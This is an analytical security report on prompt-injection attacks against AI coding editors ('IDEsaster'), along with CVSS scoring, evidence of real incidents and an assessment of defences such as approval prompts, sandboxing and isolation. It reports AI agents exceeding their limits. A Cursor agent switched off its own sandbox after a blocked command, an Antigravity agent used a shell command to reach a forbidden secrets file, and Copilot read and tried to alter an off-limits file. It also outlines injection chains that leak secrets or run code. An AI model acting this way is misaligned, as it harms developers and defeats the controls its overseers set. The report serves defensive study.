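Anthropic responded to the case studies by adding a security warning to Claude Code's documentation. This was arguably acceptable, because Anthropic does not make the editors that Claude Code works with and cannot change how they react to a file. Maloyan and Namiot also rate Claude Code the least vulnerable of the five coding tools they compare, partly because it asks for permission before sensitive operations. If they are right, an attack would usually work only if the user had let the agent edit files without asking.

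But a warning only helps developers who read it and change what they do, and the *Cuckoo Attack* survey suggests that many would not. A warning also gives companies no fix to install. A company can protect its developers from Cursor's flaws by requiring version 1.7, but for Claude Code it has to control how each developer uses the product.

### Why one flaw has two severity scores

A CVSS score combines several ratings, including how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether the victim has to take part and how much damage follows. GitHub scored Roo Code's workspace flaw 8.1 and NVD scored it 9.8, and their ratings differ only on difficulty, which CVSS calls attack complexity. GitHub rated it high, meaning that success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, and NVD rated it low. Their scores for Roo Code's schema leak differ for the same reason.

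The gap between the scores is wider for Cursor's settings flaw, where GitHub also assumed that the attacker needs some existing access and NVD assumed none. JetBrains scored the Junie flaw as a difficult local attack that needs the victim's involvement, while NVD scored it as an easy remote attack that requires nothing from the victim.

Most of these differences depend on whether getting a prompt injection through is a serious obstacle for an attacker. NVD's low complexity rating matches Marzouk's assumption that an attacker will eventually succeed. GitHub's rating fits the evidence better, since most injections now fail against the best-defended models.

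GitHub and NVD both assume that the victim does nothing, which isn't quite right, because someone has to set the agent to work on material containing the attacker's text. Zed's record uses the newer version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, which has an intermediate option, "passive", for a victim who does something ordinary without realising its effect. That option describes these attacks well, but because of the version difference, Zed's 8.5 is not directly comparable with the other scores.

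### Evidence of real attacks

CVSS scores measure how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone has carried one out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) separately notes exploitation status in many CVE records, and it lists "none" for at least nine of the ten case-study CVEs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. CISA made these assessments within about three days of publication, and within half an hour for Cursor's schema leak, so they cannot reflect later attacks. CISA also reserves "none" for flaws without a public demonstration, but it gave CVE-2025-53773 that label on 13 August 2025, when MITRE's record already linked to Rehberger's post explaining and demonstrating the attack.

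EPSS, an automated forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, gives a later but indirect indication. The 2026 forecasts for eight of the flaws ranged from 0.06%, for Copilot's workspace flaw in April, to 0.53%, for Roo Code's workspace flaw in October. GCVE lists both figures. The forecasts depend on detected attacks, and an attack through an ordinary editor feature is hard to detect.

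Roger Grimes, an adviser at the security training company KnowBe4, told ReversingLabs, "I'm unaware of a single real-world attack involving both AI and an IDE." The undated article discusses Marzouk's post, so it appeared in December 2025 or later. The remark shows only what one experienced person had heard of by then. In the same article, Randolph Barr of the security company Cequence says routine vulnerability scans may miss such attacks because the editor is working as its makers intended, which could make reports scarce.

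An incident in July 2025 partly contradicts Grimes. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an intruder obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. Amazon's build process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0. Lazzaro's *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (2025) reports that this code contained a prompt telling the agent to wipe users' files and disrupt their Amazon cloud services, and that the version was available for two days.

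The attack failed because the malicious code contained a syntax error. AWS withdrew the version, released 1.85.0 and told customers to remove the old one. The intruder reportedly wanted to embarrass Amazon over its security, not to do damage. The incident counts against a broad reading of Grimes's remark, because it was a real intrusion that sent hostile instructions to an AI agent inside an editor. However, it was not an IDEsaster attack, because the intruder tampered with the product itself and so did not need to plant text in a project or exploit an editor feature.

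Lazzaro describes two other cases from 2025 that caused actual harm, but neither used Marzouk's chain. Zak Cole, a developer of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lost the contents of a digital wallet after installing conventional malware disguised as a Cursor extension. The security firm CrowdStrike saw several groups steal credentials through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Lazzaro wrote that, as of 15 December 2025, no breach of AI coding tools had led to a wide-scale attack.

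The 43 hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub in 2026 show that people do plant hostile instructions where coding agents will read them, but not that any agent harmed someone by obeying them. A successful schema leak would be particularly easy to overlook, since the only sign of it on the network would be one more web request from the editor.

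## Marzouk's proposed defences and how they have held up

Marzouk's post proposes a design principle, Secure for AI, and practical measures for users and makers of AI IDEs. The IDEsaster flaws arose because makers added agents to editors without reconsidering what the editors' older features could do, and the principle addresses this cause. The practical measures are meant to break the attack chain or limit the damage.

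### Secure for AI

According to ReversingLabs, Secure for AI means that anyone who designs or configures a system must explicitly consider how people could use or misuse its existing and planned AI components. Marzouk presents it as an extension of two established principles, secure by design and secure by default. The first means that a maker builds protection into a product from the start instead of leaving customers to add it, and the second means that the product is safe with the settings it ships with.

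An editor can meet both standards and still be open to Marzouk's attacks. For example, downloading schemas automatically was a reasonable default until agents could write the JSON files. Under Secure for AI, an editor's maker must reassess such features once an agent can trigger them, preferably before the agent ships, since the definition includes planned components. The definition also covers configuration, so it applies to companies that connect an agent to their own systems.

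Marzouk expects the same gap in other software. Resilient Cyber's summary of the interview mentions cloud environments, collaboration tools and the pipelines that build and release programs. The Hacker News describes one such case from the same period. Attackers could use prompt injection to hijack AI agents connected to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project. Marzouk called the case "another example of why the 'Secure for AI' principle is needed".

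### How it differs from ordinary threat modelling

Most of the reactions ReversingLabs collected were favourable. Willy Leichter of PointGuard AI called the idea "important and overdue". David Brumley of Bugcrowd said makers should evaluate every editor feature as if a malicious AI were using it on the developer's behalf. Nearly all the people quoted work for security companies, which benefit from concern about AI, so their praise is weak evidence.

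A sceptic could reply that security engineers already do this and call it threat modelling. They list who might attack a system, how and with what result, and they repeat the exercise when the system changes, as it clearly does when it gains an agent that reads strangers' text and writes files. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs supports the principle but concedes that "the attack surface is not new", and he links it to an earlier CISA warning that AI is no exception to secure by design. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers web browsers with built-in agents, also suggests that many of the problems are old. It compares the attacks to ones that web developers spent years learning to prevent.

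The sceptic is right that Secure for AI contains no new method, and it doesn't help a maker decide which of an editor's many features to check first or how much risk to accept. But Marzouk's complaint is that makers of AI IDEs left the base IDE out of their threat models altogether. Pointing this out is useful if many companies overlooked it, even if a careful engineer wouldn't need the reminder. Krell similarly says that Marzouk's contribution is to make the gap specific.

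The security firm Pillar Security has since published something closer to a method. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists questions to ask about any system with an agent, including what the agent can write, which components read what it writes, and which of those components run code outside the agent's restrictions. An editor's maker who worked through these questions should have found both the PHP setting and the workspace file. The schema leak would be easier to miss because it runs no code.

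Developers' complaints also suggest that product design is a large part of the problem. In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) analysed 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems in AI coding tools. They sorted the problems into ten categories and attributed seven to the system around the model, two to the model and one to both. Often the model proposed an action and the product carried it out without enforcing the developer's restrictions. In one case the team reproduced, Copilot read a secrets file that the settings had placed off limits, and tried to change it.

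This supports Secure for AI only indirectly. The seven out of ten are categories, not incidents, and the posts are mostly unconfirmed user accounts. Of the 297 posts about security, 2.7% mentioned prompt injection, while 28.3% described a tool deleting files or folders. Most of these developers were dealing with an agent that misbehaved without any attacker. Even so, a product that enforced its own restrictions would help whether or not there was an attacker.

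### Advice to users

Marzouk advises developers to use agents only on trusted projects, to connect only to trusted MCP servers, and to check web pages and other added sources for hidden instructions. Following this advice closes off some injection routes, but it is demanding for users, partly because agents are especially useful for making sense of unfamiliar code. Even a trusted project can contain a stranger's bug report, and a trusted MCP server can pass on text from elsewhere, so Marzouk also tells users to learn where each tool gets its data.

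Nobody can find invisible characters by reading carefully. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that teams sign, review and track rule files as they do source code, and that agents flag any changes. These measures would be more reliable than reading, but they don't cover web pages or bug reports.

Visual Studio Code asks users whether they trust a project when they open it, and some makers treat the answer as a security boundary. In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that makers had relaxed normal browser protections to help their agents, which gave a web page or local file ways to reach the computer running the browser. Anthropic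 and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying users had already been asked whether they trusted the project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

Weizman gave no figures. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, although the technical details are well documented. If Weizman is even roughly right, advice to work only in trusted projects relies on a decision that many people make without thinking.

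### What each measure can stop

Most of Marzouk's other measures are for makers, though users and their employers can apply some of them too.

| Measure | Link it breaks | What it leaves open | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injection routes | Prompt injection | Text the agent has to read for its work | The agent has less information |
| Prompt hardening | Prompt injection | Wording that the model still obeys | Very little |
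| Narrow tool permissions | Tool call | Harmful use of files the agent may still write | Some legitimate tasks fail |
| Human approval | Tool call | Misleading prompts, tired users, editors that react early | Frequent interruptions |
| Review of editor features | Editor feature | Features that reviewers missed or that makers add later | Useful features may go |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Editor feature, for data leaks | Code execution, and leaks through permitted sites | Blocked downloads |
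| Sandboxing of the agent's commands | None in the IDEsaster chain | Programs outside the sandbox that act on the agent's files | Some commands fail |
| Isolation of the whole editor | None, but it limits the damage | Anything inside the isolated environment | Setup for each project |

Prompt hardening means strengthening the maker's standing instructions so that the model is less likely to obey planted text. It takes little effort and is worth doing, but it depends entirely on how the model behaves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* warns that a model update can make a previously safe workflow unsafe, so makers would have to retest their instructions with each new model.

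Narrow permissions are more dependable, provided they apply to the whole agent, because a limit on one tool is weak if another tool can do the same job. The security company Mindgard describes a case in Google's AI IDE, Antigravity, where the agent's file-reading tool could not open a file of secrets, so the agent tried to reach it by running a command. Makers also exempt commands that sound harmless, but Cohen and colleagues found that a command with a read-only name could still have dangerous effects.

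The most important permission in the IDEsaster chain is the right to write files. Makers can block writes to a list of settings files, but it is easy to leave some out, as the workspace-file bypasses showed. Allowing writes only to named file types would be safer, though the agent would often have to ask for permission to write others.

Marzouk also advises makers to test their tools for older kinds of bug, such as faulty checks on file locations. Such testing doesn't address editor features, but it could have caught flaws like the one in Roo Code's search tool.

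### The limits of human approval

Marzouk recommends that users require human approval wherever a product offers it, but this protection can fail. In Marzouk's tests, the schema leak still happened with approval controls on, while the editor was previewing the change. The editor evidently processed the proposed file to display it, and requested the schema before the developer had accepted or rejected the change.

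In the later podcast interview, Marzouk said that an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times. Each request makes developers less likely to read the next, and those who tire of reading them switch to "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking. Better timing would not solve this problem.

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, further weakens the case for approval. The cloud security firm found that six assistants could change a sensitive file outside the project while showing the user only the name of a harmless file inside it, or without asking the user in time. The assistants were Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and Augment. In several, the agent's reasoning identified the real file, but the user never saw this.

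AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's reports but had not announced fixes when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that approval means little if the prompt conceals what the user is approving. This seems the better argument, because even a careful developer could not have made the right choice from the information on screen.

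Claude Code now warns about such edits. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's account, which lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

Wiz recommends that prompts show the file's real location, warn clearly if it is outside the project, and appear before the agent writes anything. These changes would fix the flaws Wiz found but would not be enough to stop Marzouk's attack on editor settings. In that attack, the prompt could correctly name the settings file and show the new line, but the developer would still need to know that the line makes the editor run a program.

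Asking users to approve fewer, more important actions would help more. Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit approval when an agent creates or changes something that the computer will later run automatically. Such changes are rare enough that users might still pay attention to the prompts. Mindgard recommends approval for every terminal command, which it says eliminates the largest class of direct attacks. But an agent in the IDEsaster chain may never run a terminal command, so this rule alone would not stop the attack. NVIDIA says in its guidance on coding agents that approving an action once and letting it run many times is not an adequate control.

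### Why isolation comes first

Marzouk told Resilient Cyber that isolation in containers or virtual machines was the most important control. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter and separates programs from the rest of the machine, but it shares the core of that machine's operating system. Marzouk's next priorities were secure defaults that people cannot easily override, then company-wide monitoring of agents.

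The argument for isolation is that it can still help after the other defences have failed. Prompt hardening works only if the model resists the attack, approval only if the user notices it, and feature review only if the maker found the dangerous feature. In a well-isolated environment, the attacker's program may run, but it cannot reach the developer's personal files or the keys to other projects unless someone has put them in that environment.

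Isolation can work against IDEsaster only if the editor itself runs inside the isolated environment. Marzouk also advises makers of AI coding tools to run an agent's commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. This is a much narrower measure because the editor stays outside the sandbox.

In Pillar's 2026 research, Cohen and colleagues report that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could get around their sandboxes, almost always by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. This strongly supports Marzouk's diagnosis, since the same weakness appeared in products that sandbox the agent. It also suggests that sandboxing commands is not enough.

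Makers fixed five of the seven problems in Pillar's series. Google agreed that the two affecting only Antigravity were valid but downgraded them because it considered them hard to exploit. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, but the makers' fixes confirm that most of the flaws were real.

Pillar found that agents in three products could reach the service that manages containers on the developer's machine and use its wider privileges. A container gives little protection if the agent inside it can control that service.

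The agent also must not be able to override the restrictions. NVIDIA argues for enforcing them in the operating system, because coding agents run arbitrary code by design. Forever's work on Cursor, which has since received a fix, shows the risk. According to Zorz, when the sandbox blocked a command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the attacker's page had told it to. This supports Marzouk's call for defaults that are hard to override.

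Isolation does not protect what is inside the container, including the project's source code and any passwords it needs. If the editor can reach the internet, a schema request can still leak a password. NVIDIA therefore recommends supplying secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent, and managing sandboxes so that code and secrets do not build up in them. Malicious code can also leave the container as part of the finished project and run on another machine.

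Setting up an isolated environment takes work, and some development tools need access to devices or accounts outside it. That may be why developers recommend other measures more often. Among 1,318 Reddit comments with practical suggestions, Akhond and colleagues counted 345 that advised safer settings, 239 manual code review, 232 version control and 105 sandboxing. The comments don't show which measures people actually use. Version control helps with deleted files, which many of the posts were about, but it cannot undo the theft of a key.

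### Outgoing connections and editor features

A list of permitted websites would stop the schema leak at its final step, even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions and the user had noticed nothing. The list has to apply to the editor as well as the agent's tools. It would not stop an attacker's program from running, but it could keep that program from sending out any data it collects.

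Developers regularly download packages and consult documentation, so a strict list of allowed domains gets in the way of ordinary work. Mindgard reports that the default lists in several AI IDEs include permissive domains. An attacker who can receive data through any allowed domain can get around the restriction.

Of Marzouk's proposed measures, reviewing the editor's features follows most directly from Secure for AI. The browser flaws that Forever found support this measure. They also show that the review must cover new features as well as old ones, because makers had weakened those browsers' protections specifically to make the browsers useful to agents. Codex and Visual Studio Code still had no fix when Forever published its findings on 29 October 2026.

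Makers would have to repeat the review with every release, and the simplest remedy, turning a feature off, annoys the people who rely on it. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording whether each file came from the user, the project or the agent. An editor could then keep downloading schemas for files the developer wrote, but ask before downloading them for files the agent wrote. This would preserve more of the convenience, but the record would have to stay with a file when it is copied or renamed, and many files in an AI IDE have more than one author.
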